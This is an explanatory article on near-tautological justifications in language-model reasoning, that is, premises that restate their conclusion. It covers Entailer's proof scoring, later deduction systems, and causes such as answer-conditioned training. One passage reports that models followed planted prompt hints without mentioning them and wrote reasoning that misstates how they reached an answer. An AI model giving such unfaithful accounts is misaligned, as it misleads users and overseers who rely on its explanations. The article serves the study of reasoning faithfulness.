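# Near-tautological justifications in language-model reasoning

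## What a near-tautological justification is

A near-tautological justification is an argument or explanation in which one premise nearly repeats the claim at issue and the other premises add little support. It looks like a proof, but it gives a reader who doubted the conclusion no better grounds for accepting it. The term comes from research on language models, which often write out reasons along with their answers. People use those reasons to decide whether to trust an answer, and a reason that only repeats the answer doesn't help them decide.

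Suppose somebody wonders whether a suit of armor conducts electricity. One answer is "A suit of armor conducts electricity because armor is made of metal and metals conduct electricity." This gives grounds for the claim, because the person can check both premises without testing the armor itself. Another answer is "A suit of armor conducts electricity because electricity can pass through armor, and armor is worn by knights." Both premises are true, but the first restates the claim in slightly different words and the second has nothing to do with electricity, so the person has no more reason to believe the claim than before.

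The example comes from *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a set of 5,957 multiple-choice questions modeled on open-book exams. The "book" is 1,326 elementary science facts, including that metals conduct electricity. To answer a question, a test taker typically has to combine a fact from the book with a piece of common knowledge, in this case that a suit of armor is made of metal. The good reply above states both facts and combines them.

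### The working vocabulary

The *hypothesis* is the claim that needs support, such as "a suit of armor conducts electricity." A *premise* is a statement someone offers to support it. Premises *entail* the hypothesis if someone who believed them would also accept the hypothesis.

This is deliberately looser than entailment in formal logic. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces guidelines under which a text t entails a hypothesis h if "typically, a human reading t would infer that h is most likely ...". The reader may use ordinary background knowledge, such as that companies have CEOs. Entailment is also directional, so the hypothesis need not entail the text. In the good reply, the entailment runs only one way. Nobody could infer that armor is made of metal just from the fact that it conducts electricity, since it might be leather soaked in salt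 water. In the bad reply, the entailment runs both ways, because if armor conducts electricity, then electricity can pass through it. When the hypothesis also entails the premise, that is a warning sign of a near-tautological justification, but not conclusive evidence.

A *decomposition* is a set of premises that someone proposes as jointly entailing a hypothesis. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) test a decomposition by asking whether proving the premises would be "contextually sufficient" to prove the hypothesis. A premise can have its own decomposition. For example, "armor is made of metal" follows from "armor is made of steel" and "steel is a metal". Stacking decompositions produces an *entailment tree*, with the hypothesis at the root and facts that need no further support at the leaves. In *Explaining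 Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) assembled 1,840 such trees for grade-school science questions. They trained three students to write the trees and told them to make each step a conclusion that "a person would typically infer".

Most reasoning that models write is less structured than a tree. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. For the armor question, the model might first note what a lego brick, a wooden table and a T-shirt each consist of, then turn to the armor. A *rationale* is free text that explains an answer, written before or after the answer itself. Either can contain a near-tautological justification, but the repeated claim is harder to identify because there are no numbered premises.

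### The definition and its forms

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) gave the original definition in *Entailer*, which describes a question-answering system that supported its answers with entailment trees. When they sorted the system's reasoning errors, they labeled one group "near-tautologies", of the form "X because 1. X', 2. ...", where X is the hypothesis and X' nearly repeats it. They objected that such a proof offers little new information. In the armor case, X' is "electricity can pass through armor", and the second premise is about the knights.

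The simplest form is a paraphrase followed by some filler, as with the knights, though sometimes even the filler is missing. One explanation from Macaw, an older question-answering system that Tafjord and colleagues used for comparison, was that speaking with a witness is an example of data collection because data collection is when a researcher speaks with a witness. Entailer's proof for the same question is only slightly better. Its premises are that interviewing a witness is an example of data collection and that interviewing a witness requires speaking with that witness, so the first premise differs from the hypothesis by only one synonym. Human raters in the study judged, among other things, whether an explanation introduced something new and useful or merely reworded the conclusion.

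A premise can also be an equivalent reformulation of the hypothesis, true in exactly the same circumstances, though the wording may differ. In "A suit of armor conducts electricity because armor is not an electrical insulator," the premise replaces "conducts electricity" with "is not an electrical insulator," which means the same thing for everyday purposes. Mathematicians often prove a theorem by proving an equivalent statement, and showing that the two are equivalent can be the hard part. Equivalence becomes a problem when it is obvious and the new wording is as open to doubt as the old.

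A justification can also contain its conclusion in a definition or an assumption, as in "A suit of armor conducts electricity because armor is a conductor, and a conductor is anything that conducts electricity." The definition is true, and neither premise alone reads like the hypothesis. This form is easy to miss because it has the same structure as the good argument that armor is metal and metal conducts electricity. In both, a thing belongs to a kind and the kind has a property. The difference is in how someone would learn the first premise. A person can tell that armor is metal by looking at it or picking it up. Without knowing that it is metal, they can tell that it is a conductor only by testing whether it conducts electricity, which is the claim being justified.

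The last form doesn't even look like an argument. Asked "Which of these objects conducts electricity, and why?", a model writes, "A suit of armor is the object that conducts electricity." Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, call this a *vacuous rationale*, a sentence that combines the question with the answer and adds nothing else. Their example, for a question about where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh, is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They built such sentences as a baseline for measuring better rationales, but they also describe them as common in what models write on their own.

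Some small models still do something similar. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), models had to explain how two apparently contradictory statements could be reconciled. Some small models reused phrases from the two statements without explaining anything, at least when they answered directly. Letting them reason first could reduce the problem.

Deciding whether a premise is useful or nearly repeats the conclusion is partly a judgment call. The scoring guidelines of Weir and colleagues grade a decomposition from 1 to 5 and cap it at 2 if any premise essentially restates the conclusion without adding or removing information. The cap does not apply if another premise links the paraphrase to the hypothesis. Entailer's proof that a jacuzzi is a source of heat at the resort seems to qualify for this exception. Its premises are that a jacuzzi is a kind of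 hot tub and that a hot tub is a source of heat. The second premise is the hypothesis with one noun changed, but a reader who has never heard of a jacuzzi learns something from the pair. Whether a justification is near-tautological therefore depends on the whole set of premises and, to some degree, on what the reader already knows.

### Valid, and still no help

The inference in most of these examples is valid. If electricity can pass through armor, then armor conducts electricity, so a checker that tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises will accept the inference.

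Weir and colleagues show this by scoring the armor question in worked examples they wrote for the language models doing the grading. The decomposition "armor is made of metal" and "metal conducts electricity" gets 5 out of 5. The decomposition "metal conducts electricity" and "a suit of armor conducts electricity" gets 2. Both premises in the second decomposition get full marks for factuality and relevance, and the conclusion must follow because the hypothesis is one of the premises. The only low mark is a 1 for redundancy, given to the premise that restates the hypothesis.

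False claims can be justified in the same way. For example, one could argue that a wooden table conducts electricity because current can flow through wooden tables, and tables are furniture. Another worked example uses the false hypothesis that natural selection cannot occur without competition for unlimited resources. One decomposition starts from the premise that such competition is necessary for natural selection. The decomposition gets a 2 on the score sheet because this premise restates the hypothesis, yet the premise itself gets 5 out of 5 for factuality. The factuality score looks like a mistake, and a telling one, because the people who wrote the sheet were setting a standard for careful grading.

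A good decomposition supports a doubtful claim with premises that are less doubtful. In Tafjord and colleagues' armor example, the system gave the hypothesis an uncertain score when it rated the statement directly, but rated both metal premises as very likely true. A near-repeat cannot help in this way, because any doubt about X is also a doubt about X'. Every valid deduction, including the metal argument, in a sense contains its conclusion, so it can only help someone who knows the premises but has not yet put them together.

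### Begging the question

Philosophers call this fault *begging the question* and have studied it for more than two thousand years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Fallacies* illustrates it with an argument from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately: unbounded freedom of speech must always benefit the state, because it is highly conducive to the community's interest that everyone enjoy perfectly unlimited liberty to express their sentiments. The premise restates the conclusion in different words.

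A second example in the article depends on a disputed word. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but not everyone agrees that capital punishment is murder. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it requires an act of murder assumes the answer, as in the "conductor" argument.

Both arguments are valid, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article classes begging the question as an epistemic fault, one in what the argument gives a person reason to believe, rather than a logical fault. It reserves the term *circular reasoning* for versions with more than one inference, such as believing the Bible because it is the word of God and believing in God because the Bible attests to God's existence. Work on language models often uses the term more broadly, for any argument that uses its conclusion, or something equivalent, as a premise. In that sense, a near-tautological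 justification is the shortest kind of circular reasoning, with a single step from the disguised conclusion to the conclusion itself.

Much of this is already in Aristotle's *Topics*, which lists five ways to beg a question. The most obvious is to assume the very point at issue, which is easy to catch when the wording is the same but easier to miss when it differs. Another is to assume an equivalent reformulation, a statement that entails the conclusion and is entailed by it. An example is assuming that a square's side is incommensurable with its diagonal to show that the diagonal is incommensurable with the side.

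Aristotle also counts it as begging the question to assume a conclusion one part at a time. In his example, someone who wants to show that medicine is the science of health and of disease asks the opponent to grant first that it is the science of health, then that it is the science of disease. Modern graders disagree with him. In one worked example from Weir and colleagues, the hypothesis that the Moon and Earth are two objects rests on the premises that Earth is an object and that the Moon is an object, and it scores a perfect 5. The disagreement may come from a difference in purpose. A program that searches for proofs benefits from splitting a compound claim into parts that it can look up separately, whereas an opponent in a debate who grants both parts has already granted the conclusion.

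In *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle also explains what the five ways have in common. A demonstration starts from premises more certain than its conclusion, while begging the question means trying to prove something that is not self-evident by means of itself. A premise as uncertain as the conclusion cannot serve as a starting point, even if using it does not strictly beg the question. Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2001 that some question-begging arguments may still give the person addressed a good reason to believe the conclusion. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) argues that Lippert-Rasmussen fails to show this, partly because it is questionable whether the arguments themselves supply the reasons.

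### Three neighboring faults

Strictly, a tautology is a statement that is true whatever the facts are, such as "a suit of armor conducts electricity or it does not". The premise of a near-tautological justification does depend on the facts, since "electricity can pass through armor" would be false if smiths made armor from dry wood. The step from premise to hypothesis is nearly tautological. Aristotle says that people who reason this way "merely say a particular thing is, if it is". The step is only "near" tautological because the premise and hypothesis can differ slightly in meaning. For instance, electricity "can pass through" a poor conductor at a high enough voltage, so the paraphrase is slightly weaker than the claim that armor conducts electricity.

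A near-tautological justification is usually short and reads smoothly to the end. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for a different problem, in which a model keeps repeating the same digits or statements and may never reach an answer.

Near-tautological justifications can also be confused with explanations that misreport how a model reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts experiments in which cutting a chain of thought short or inserting errors into it often left the answer unchanged, and others in which models followed planted hints without mentioning them. Suppose a model picks the suit of armor because of a hint in the prompt and then writes the metal argument. The argument gives good reasons for the hypothesis but a false account of how the model arrived at it.

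An explanation can also make no unsupported claims and still be nearly tautological. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), language models explained decisions that separate detector programs had made about the causes of measurement incidents. The author rated 50 of the explanations and judged 46 of them faithful, meaning true to the detector's decision and its evidence. Ten of the 50 came from llama3.2, one of the smaller models. None of those ten contained an unsupported claim, but eight restated the definition of the cause without using the evidence.

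## How a self-checking proof search can select restated premises

Entailer, the system whose error analysis introduced the term "near-tautologies", checked each proof before using it. It discarded premises that its own language model rated as false and inferences that the model rated as invalid. Restated premises could pass both checks because neither tested whether a premise restated the hypothesis. Under the scoring rule applied next, a restatement could even score higher than a real decomposition.

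### How Entailer builds a proof

Tafjord and colleagues wanted answers that follow from statements the model accepts, meaning those it answers yes to when asked whether they are true. They trained one model, with 11 billion parameters, to do three jobs. It writes premises that may entail a given hypothesis. It scores a single statement from 0 to 1 for whether it is true. It also scores whether the inference from premises to a hypothesis holds, whether or not the premises are true. For the hypothesis "a paperclip is made of metal," the model wrote that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal. It scored the first premise at 0.995 and the inference at 0.998.

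To answer a multiple-choice question, Entailer turns each option into a hypothesis and looks for the best proof of each one. In its most accurate configuration, it samples six sets of premises for the hypothesis. It throws out any set in which a premise or the inference scores below 0.5, then computes a proof score for the rest:

$$\text{proof score} = (\text{product of the premise scores}) \times (\text{entailment score})$$

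The set with the highest proof score becomes the first step of the proof. Entailer then tries to prove each premise in the same way, but with only one sample per statement. If the proof of a premise scores higher than the model's direct rating of that premise, Entailer keeps the proof and uses its score in the multiplication one level up. Otherwise the premise stays a leaf. The tree can grow to a depth of three. After the search, Entailer picks the option whose proof scores highest.

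The top-level hypothesis is an exception because it must have at least a one-step proof, even if the model's confidence in it is higher than in any premises. Entailer therefore has to generate premises even for simple facts that can't usefully be broken down.

Expanding a premise can repair a weak first step in a proof. For the hypothesis that a magnet will stick to a belt buckle, one of Entailer's premises was that a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic, which is close to the hypothesis. Entailer then supported this premise with two others: metal is sometimes magnetic, and a belt buckle is made of metal. The finished tree therefore gives a reason. But Entailer keeps an expansion only when the model rates the new premises highly enough. When a premise restates a false claim, good support is harder to find, so the restatement is more likely to remain unsupported.

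The training data for the two checks did not penalize restatement either. Tafjord and colleagues had an early version of the system write proofs for wrong answers, and crowdworkers labeled 3,673 of these proofs. The workers marked whether each premise was true and whether the conclusion would follow if all the premises were. For the second judgment, the instructions told them to imagine that someone had convinced them of the premises and to ask whether they would then believe the conclusion, a test that a premise repeating the conclusion would pass.

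### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to analyze the formula, and Tafjord and colleagues did not run it as an experiment. Suppose the model gives the false hypothesis "a wooden table conducts electricity" a direct score of 0.60 and then writes two possible proofs.

| | Restatement | Real decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | Electric current can flow through a wooden table: 0.70 | Wood conducts electricity: 0.30 |
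| Second premise | A wooden table is a piece of furniture: 0.98 | A wooden table is made of wood: 0.95 |
| Inference | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Proof score | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The restatement scores 0.67, which is higher than the model's direct score for the hypothesis, so Entailer would keep this proof at any level of the tree. The real decomposition scores only 0.26, and in practice Entailer would discard it before multiplying, because its first premise scores below the cutoff of 0.5. Yet the decomposition is more useful to a reader, because it shows that the hypothesis depends on a false claim about wood, which the restatement leaves out.

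The restatement raises the score only because the model scores two wordings of the same claim differently. If the paraphrase also scored 0.60, the proof would score 0.60 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 0.57, which is below the direct score. Because the proof score is a product of scores that cannot exceed 1, it can never be higher than the score of the restated premise.

A real decomposition can raise the score by drawing on knowledge that the direct rating missed, as the premises of the metal argument for the suit of armor do. A paraphrase adds no knowledge, and because the same model rates both wordings, whatever misled it about the first will probably mislead it about the second. The paraphrase is therefore not an independent check, and the extra 0.10 reflects the model's sensitivity to wording.

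Taking the best of several samples makes this worse. Suppose the model's scores for different paraphrases are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.70. If Entailer drew one paraphrase, the premise score would average 0.60 and the proof score 0.57. If it drew six independently and kept the best, the averages would rise to about 0.67 and 0.64. The increase is not evidence that wooden tables conduct, because Entailer tends to pick whichever paraphrase the model happened to overrate. The score of a premise already at 0.99 can barely rise, so the procedure raises the scores of doubtful claims more than those of well-supported ones. The effect would be smaller if the model's errors on different paraphrases were correlated. However, Tafjord and colleagues found that six samples always gave slightly higher accuracy than one.

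Multiplying the scores can also favor a restatement. Suppose the proof of the right answer has two premises at 0.85 each and an inference at 0.90. Its score is 0.65, just below the 0.67 for the wooden table, so Entailer would choose the wrong answer. Each premise in the losing proof is more credible than the paraphrase, but two uncertain premises lower that proof's score. The restatement's proof has only one uncertain premise, because its second premise is a truism.

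Middling scores like these are probably less common than the example suggests. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, reused Entailer's model and found that its raw scores were highly skewed toward 0 and 1. A restatement may therefore not need lucky wording to pass. If the model scores a false hypothesis close to 1, it will probably score the paraphrase close to 1 too, and the proof will pass every check.

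### The errors and the human ratings

Tafjord and colleagues analyzed Entailer's mistakes on 500 test questions from the open-book science set that includes the armor question. They examined the 51 questions where the proof led to a wrong answer although the model's direct ratings picked the right one. False premises accounted for 33% of these cases and faulty questions for 20%. The remaining 47% were reasoning errors. Near-tautologies were the largest group, at 20% of the 51 cases, or about ten questions. Invalid inferences made up 10%. In another 9%, the system reasoned backward from an effect to a supposed cause or requirement, as when it concluded that cooking requires a fire because cooking requires heat and fire can provide heat. The last 8% ignored exceptions, as in the argument that strawberries have their seeds inside because fruits often do.

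The 20% covers only questions that Entailer got wrong and the other method got right, so it is not the overall rate of near-tautologies in Entailer's proofs. In its best configuration, Entailer answered 75.2% of the 500 questions correctly and 124 incorrectly. If the error analysis used that configuration, it left 73 of the wrong answers unclassified. Premises that nearly repeat the claim also appear in proofs of correct answers. In one such proof, the claim is that an animal can hunt by cracking open a shell, and one premise is that an animal can catch prey by cracking open a shell. The other premise adds only that an animal that catches prey hunts it.

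In the ten or so cases, restatement accompanied a change from a right answer to a wrong one. The model's direct score was higher for the right answer each time. For a restated proof to reverse that order, the paraphrase must have scored higher than the original wording, or the proof of the right answer must have scored too low, or both. The published categories do not distinguish these possibilities, so the cases are consistent with the analysis above but do not confirm it.

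Overall accuracy was about the same with and without proofs. On the open-book questions, the proofs and the direct ratings both scored 75.2%, so the proofs corrected about as many errors as they introduced. On QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, the proofs scored 75.4% and the direct ratings 74.1%, a difference that was not significant. Accuracy is a poor way to detect near-tautologies, since a proof that only restates a right answer counts as a success.

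Human raters could have caught restated premises, because their task included judging whether an explanation merely reworded its conclusion. Tafjord and colleagues recruited six annotators from their own institute to compare Entailer's explanations with Macaw's on 100 questions that the systems had answered correctly. The researchers mainly discuss the other ratings. The annotators judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's explanations and 34% of Macaw's. They rated about 90% of Entailer's premises as correct, and they preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of the pairs and Macaw's in 23%.

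These ratings are good evidence that Entailer's explanations were clearer than Macaw's, but weaker evidence that the explanations were informative, because a true restatement also scores well on correctness and validity. The annotators also saw only one-step proofs of right answers, so their ratings do not cover the failures in the error analysis.

### Copying a premise as the conclusion

Entailer works backward from a hypothesis to premises. Other systems from the same period worked forward, combining given facts into new conclusions until they reached the hypothesis. The corresponding fault in a forward system is copying a premise and presenting it as a new conclusion.

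Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, give an example from EntailmentWriter, an older system. The hypothesis was that planting trees prevents soil from washing away. The premises were that planting trees increases the number of trees in an environment and that tree roots reduce soil erosion. EntailmentWriter repeated the first premise as its conclusion, with a small grammatical error. Yang and colleagues' own system, NLProofS, concluded that planting trees decreases soil erosion.

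The copy is strictly a valid step, although Yang and colleagues list it as invalid. Bostrom, Zhao and colleagues (2021) had avoided this confusion in *Flexible Generation of Natural Language Deductions* by rating near-verbatim copies as a separate category. They counted a conclusion as valid only if it followed from the premises and did not trivially repeat them. By that standard, a model they trained on ordinary pairs of sentences, one entailing the other, succeeded on 8% of 100 test examples and tended to repeat the premises. A model they trained on specially constructed deductions succeeded on 73%. They had expected the first model to copy because the sentences in ordinary entailment pairs often share many words.

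In *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022) describe models as falling back on copying a premise when the two premises are incompatible. Their system, SCSearch, has to decide which pairs of facts to combine first, so they tried using this tendency as a guide. They calculated how likely the model was to repeat the first premise of each pair and gave priority to pairs for which this was unlikely.

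The guide worked poorly. Given only the facts it needed, the system proved 19.7% of the true hypotheses with this method, compared with 33.5% when it tried the pairs in order. When irrelevant facts were added to bring each set to 25, the figures fell to 0.9% and 5.3%. The full version of SCSearch, which used a trained model to judge which pairs were likely to lead toward the hypothesis, proved 52.9%. Two facts can combine well and still be irrelevant to the hypothesis, so the absence of copying is a weak guide to whether a step is useful.

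Forward systems can also copy details from the hypothesis into their conclusions. In another example from Yang and colleagues, the hypothesis was that the next new moon will occur on June 30. From two general facts about phases of the moon, neither containing a date, EntailmentWriter concluded that the next new moon would occur 28 days after June 2. The month evidently came from the hypothesis. SCSearch prevents this by hiding the hypothesis from the component that writes conclusions. Human raters judged 82% of SCSearch's steps valid, compared with 65% for a version of EntailmentWriter.

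NLProofS shows the hypothesis to its generator, but a separately trained model checks each step. This check is more independent than Entailer's, in which one model both writes and rates the premises. Yang and colleagues think the checker is probably why NLProofS avoided the two errors. But the checker had only a small measured effect on human-written science proofs. Removing its scores lowered the share of proofs that exactly matched the reference from 33.3% to 31.9%.

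The forward systems are less prone to Entailer's version of the fault because they receive their starting facts from outside. They can copy a fact or draw a bad conclusion from it, but they cannot invent a starting premise that repeats the hypothesis. Copying remained possible in later work. *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs* (2023), a follow-up to SCSearch, describes the generator's behavior as "not well-defined" when two premises yield no meaningful new conclusion.

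### Whether later systems had the same problem

The clearest report comes from Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), who built directly on Entailer in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*. Their system let users correct false premises and stored the corrections for later questions. They concluded that it still needed methods to avoid "uninteresting (near-tautologous) proofs". They also found that a high proof score did not reliably indicate good reasoning. In a sample of 50 questions where stored corrections had changed a wrong answer to a right one, 12 of the winning proofs were incoherent. In each, the system had retrieved an irrelevant fact that shared words with the question and connected it to the right answer.

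Kassner and colleagues replaced the search for a single best proof with a network of statements about all the answer options, then changed the model's true-or-false ratings where necessary to reduce contradictions. On one set of science questions, the share of inferences consistent with the model's own ratings rose from 87.0% to 96.1%, while accuracy rose only from 79.4% to 79.9%. The researchers identified five main causes of failure in 50 wrong answers, and near-tautology was not among them. The most common were missing inferences and false beliefs, at about 30% each. Restatement may still have contributed, because the researchers chose their own categories, and one covered cases in which the system wrote irrelevant inferences and missed an important one. In principle, a paraphrase could make one mistaken claim count twice, because it enters the network as a separate statement with its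 own weight.

In *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*, Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2022) removed one premise from a proof and asked their system to recover it. The system could always "solve" the task by assuming the hypothesis itself, which they call a vacuous proof. They saw no easy way to rule this out because they could not find a general principle for deciding which statements are basic enough to serve as premises. For example, both a short definition and a long description of photosynthesis can be premises.

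The system removes outputs that copy an input word for word, but not paraphrases. It also tests each proposed premise by checking whether it and the known premise together yield the original conclusion. This test catches many bad steps. In a sample of steps from the whole search, human raters judged 72.5% valid with the system's checks and 40.4% without them. But a premise that restates the conclusion should pass the test easily, because the conclusion follows directly from it.

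Sprague and colleagues also report a related error, in which the known premise already contains the conclusion. In one case, the premise was that a substance is highly reflective, conducts electricity and has a high melting point, and the conclusion was that it has a high melting point. No other premise was needed, but the system still generated one, that the substance is highly reflective and conducts electricity. They suggest preventing the system from pairing a conclusion with a premise that already entails it, but leave this for future work.

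A stricter approach is to require outside support for every leaf. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) describes a system that, like Entailer, writes its own premises while working backward, but accepts a proof only if each branch ends in a statement that follows from a collection of about 9,000 science facts or from the question itself. Under this rule, the model's 0.70 rating would not be enough for "electric current can flow through a wooden table" to count as support. The system would have to find a fact that entails the statement or break it down further.

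Like NLProofS, NELLIE also scores a proof by the lowest score in it instead of multiplying the scores together. With the invented numbers from the wooden table example, this change alone would not remove the restatement, whose score would rise from 0.67 to 0.70. But the proof of the right answer would win with a score of 0.85, because it would no longer be penalized for having two uncertain premises.

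The requirement for outside facts did not lower accuracy much. NELLIE answered 71.4% of one set of science questions correctly with a model of 3 billion parameters. Entailer scored 73.2% with its much larger model and 48.7% with one the same size as NELLIE's. The researchers examined 136 of NELLIE's wrong answers and found that the most common problem was a failure to find any proof of the right answer. Other errors came from overgeneralizing, such as inferring that penguins can fly because birds can, or from shifts in meaning between steps. The researchers also inspected 50 proofs of right answers and judged 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 had an incomplete step.

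Near-tautology is not among the error types they describe. Outside support may have made it rarer, but they did not measure this. A restatement supported by a real fact would only add a redundant step. Later guidelines that mark redundancy separately, and the accompanying TREEWISE search system, address restatement directly.

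## Why language models write justifications that repeat the claim

Entailer could select a restated premise only because its language model had written one. At least five things could lead a model to do this. Researchers have tested some by experiment and observed others in existing data, but the rest are only inferences. Most of the experiments measure only something close to restatement, such as how early a model states its answer.

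### The answer comes before the reason

Someone who is told whether a suit of armor conducts electricity can write sentences that lead up to the answer without learning what they would otherwise need to know about armor to work it out. In many training pipelines, models are given the answer in this way. Developers often have a model write chains of thought, then train a model on those that reach the correct answer. When none do, developers commonly put the correct answer in the prompt and ask for reasoning that arrives at it.

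Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested what this fix does to the training data. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reason through each of 935 math problems under two prompts. The first contained only the problem, while the second also gave the model the correct answer and asked it to reason toward that answer. They kept only the chains of thought that reached the correct answer, then trained one copy of the model on each set.

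The copy trained on chains written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, about the same as before training, while the copy trained on chains written toward the answer scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, the first copy scored 71.7% and the second 44.4%. In a version of the experiment with programming tasks, the model's score fell by 9 to 10 points. Scores did not fall on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option.

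When the prompt included the answer, it also tended to appear earlier in the chains, falling within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of them, compared with 26.6% of the others. When the two copies later solved new problems without seeing any answers, the one trained on answer-first material still gave its answer early more often, in 48.7% of its solutions compared with 36.5% for the other copy.

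Seeing the answer did little harm by itself. When the researchers left it in the prompt but replaced the request to reason toward it with a neutral instruction, the drop in MATH-500 accuracy shrank from 16.2 points to about one. They also edited the 438 chains that stated the answer early, deleting the line where it first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text. Accuracy after training on these chains rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, compared with 94.0% for chains written without the answer for the same problems.

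This is good experimental evidence that asking a model to justify an answer it can already see changes how it reasons, and that filtering for correct answers doesn't catch the change. It is weaker evidence about near-tautologies, because Lee and colleagues measured where the answer first appeared, not whether the later steps supported it. A chain can begin with x = 5 and still solve the equation properly. The deletion result suggests that many of these chains did contain usable derivations, since the model learned much more from them once the early answer was removed. Across eight models, the loss ranged from about 1 point to about 30, and it was generally largest in those that stated the answer much earlier when they could see it.

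Chen and colleagues looked more directly at what such rationales add, including some written by a model that was given both the question and the correct answer. They judged that these rationales added limited new information for CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions. But they judged the same of the human-written rationales for those questions, so the model seeing the answer before it writes the reason cannot be the whole explanation.

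### The training examples are vacuous themselves

Crowdworkers wrote the CoS-E rationales, which researchers then used widely to train and test models that explain their answers. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted all 1,221 rationales in one part of the set by hand. They found that 88.45% added no background knowledge that would help someone answer the question, though about half of those still gave away the answer.

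For a question about where to find a cheap book, the correct option was "discount store" and the whole rationale was "discount shop retail shop." A worker who was asked why a person would like a large house wrote "This word is most relevant." Other workers wrote rationales that were vacuous in Chen and colleagues' sense.

Sun and colleagues also compared CoS-E rationales with deliberately empty ones. For 100 questions, they wrote sentences that only joined the question to the correct answer, then asked raters which text they would use to explain the answer to someone who lacked the background knowledge. The raters chose the CoS-E rationale for 3% of the questions, the empty sentence for 5%, and neither for 92%.

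A later project, ECQA, collected new rationales for the same questions under a more careful procedure. In a direct comparison on 120 questions, raters found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA rationales and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones, so the questions were not to blame for the weak CoS-E rationales. CoS-E did better with these raters than in the hand sorting, but the gap between the two collections is large either way. The standard was not especially strict. One question was what you wait alongside in a reception area, and the answer was "people." The ECQA rationale, which Sun and colleagues present as a good example, begins with the statement that people wait in a reception area.

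There is fairly strong observational evidence that much training material was vacuous. The claim that models write vacuous rationales because they learned from this material is inferred from the fact that this kind of training rewards imitation. The closest experimental support is Bostrom and colleagues' comparison, in which the choice of training examples affected whether a deduction model tended to copy its premises.

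Many newer training sets consist of text from other models, which can be just as empty. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes 29,761 reasoning samples from a Qwen3 model, of which 70.6% had stock openings such as "This is a complex or challenging question." A comparable set from another model, Phi-4-reasoning, had none. A model trained on the Qwen3 samples gets thousands of examples of steps that add nothing to the reasoning, though these steps don't repeat the answer.

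### Repetition is probable text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. Words already in the text usually become more probable, because real documents keep returning to their subject. After a question about armor and electricity, "electricity can pass through armor" is therefore easy to produce. The sentence is fluent, on topic, and true if the claim is true. To write "armor is made of metal", the model has to add information that isn't in the question.

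That account of a single restated premise is an inference. Self-repetition is best documented in a more extreme form, the loops that Duan and colleagues studied in reasoning models. They wrote 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, including long divisions, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 began repeating whole statements on 44.86% of them. An ordinary instruction-following model of the same size did so on 0.76%, and Claude Opus 4.1, in its thinking mode, on 0.29%. Loops were much rarer on ordinary general-knowledge questions, where the rate was 6.00% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and zero for most of the commercial models.

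When a loop begins, the model's uncertainty about the next token drops almost to zero, and it attends mainly to the most recent text, which is already repetitive. The meaning starts to repeat before the wording does, so the model at first paraphrases what it has already written. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal representation of them and found that the text cycled through the same few groups while the wording still differed.

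This evidence is mostly observational, since it comes from comparing text that looped with text that didn't. The one cause the researchers varied directly was the randomness of token selection, and more randomness made loops rarer without eliminating them. Loops tend to start when the model is stuck and keeps writing "But" or "Wait" before another attempt. A near-tautological justification usually involves no such repeated attempts. The model paraphrases the claim once and moves on, so the mechanism that sustains a loop doesn't explain why the first paraphrase appeared.

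### Some facts have no simpler support

A model may be asked for a reason when there is no helpful one to give, as Tafjord and colleagues noticed. Their model was already very confident that Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System. The claim can be split into two premises, that the largest planet has the greatest mass and that Jupiter has the greatest mass in the Solar System, but they remark that this does not obviously make the question easier to answer.

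If "largest" means "most massive," the second premise restates the hypothesis. If it means "widest," the first premise is an unreliable generalization, because Uranus is slightly wider than Neptune but less massive. Either way, someone unsure about Jupiter's size would probably be unsure about its mass too. Better support is hard to find. A list of the planets' diameters would settle the question, but using one amounts to looking the fact up. An account of how Jupiter formed would explain why it grew so large, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who thought Saturn was larger.

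Entailer still had to prove such a fact when it was the top-level hypothesis. A person who asks a chatbot to explain every answer makes the same demand, and the model can meet it with a paraphrase.

Tafjord and colleagues offer Jupiter as an illustration and did not count such cases, so this cause is inferred from examples. The ECQA results suggest a rough limit on how much it can explain, at least for commonsense questions. When raters compared those more careful rationales with empty sentences, they preferred the real rationale for 73 of 100 questions. For the other 27, they preferred the empty sentence, liked neither or had no preference. Some of those questions may have had no helpful explanation, and others may just have received a poor one.

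### Only the final answer earns a reward

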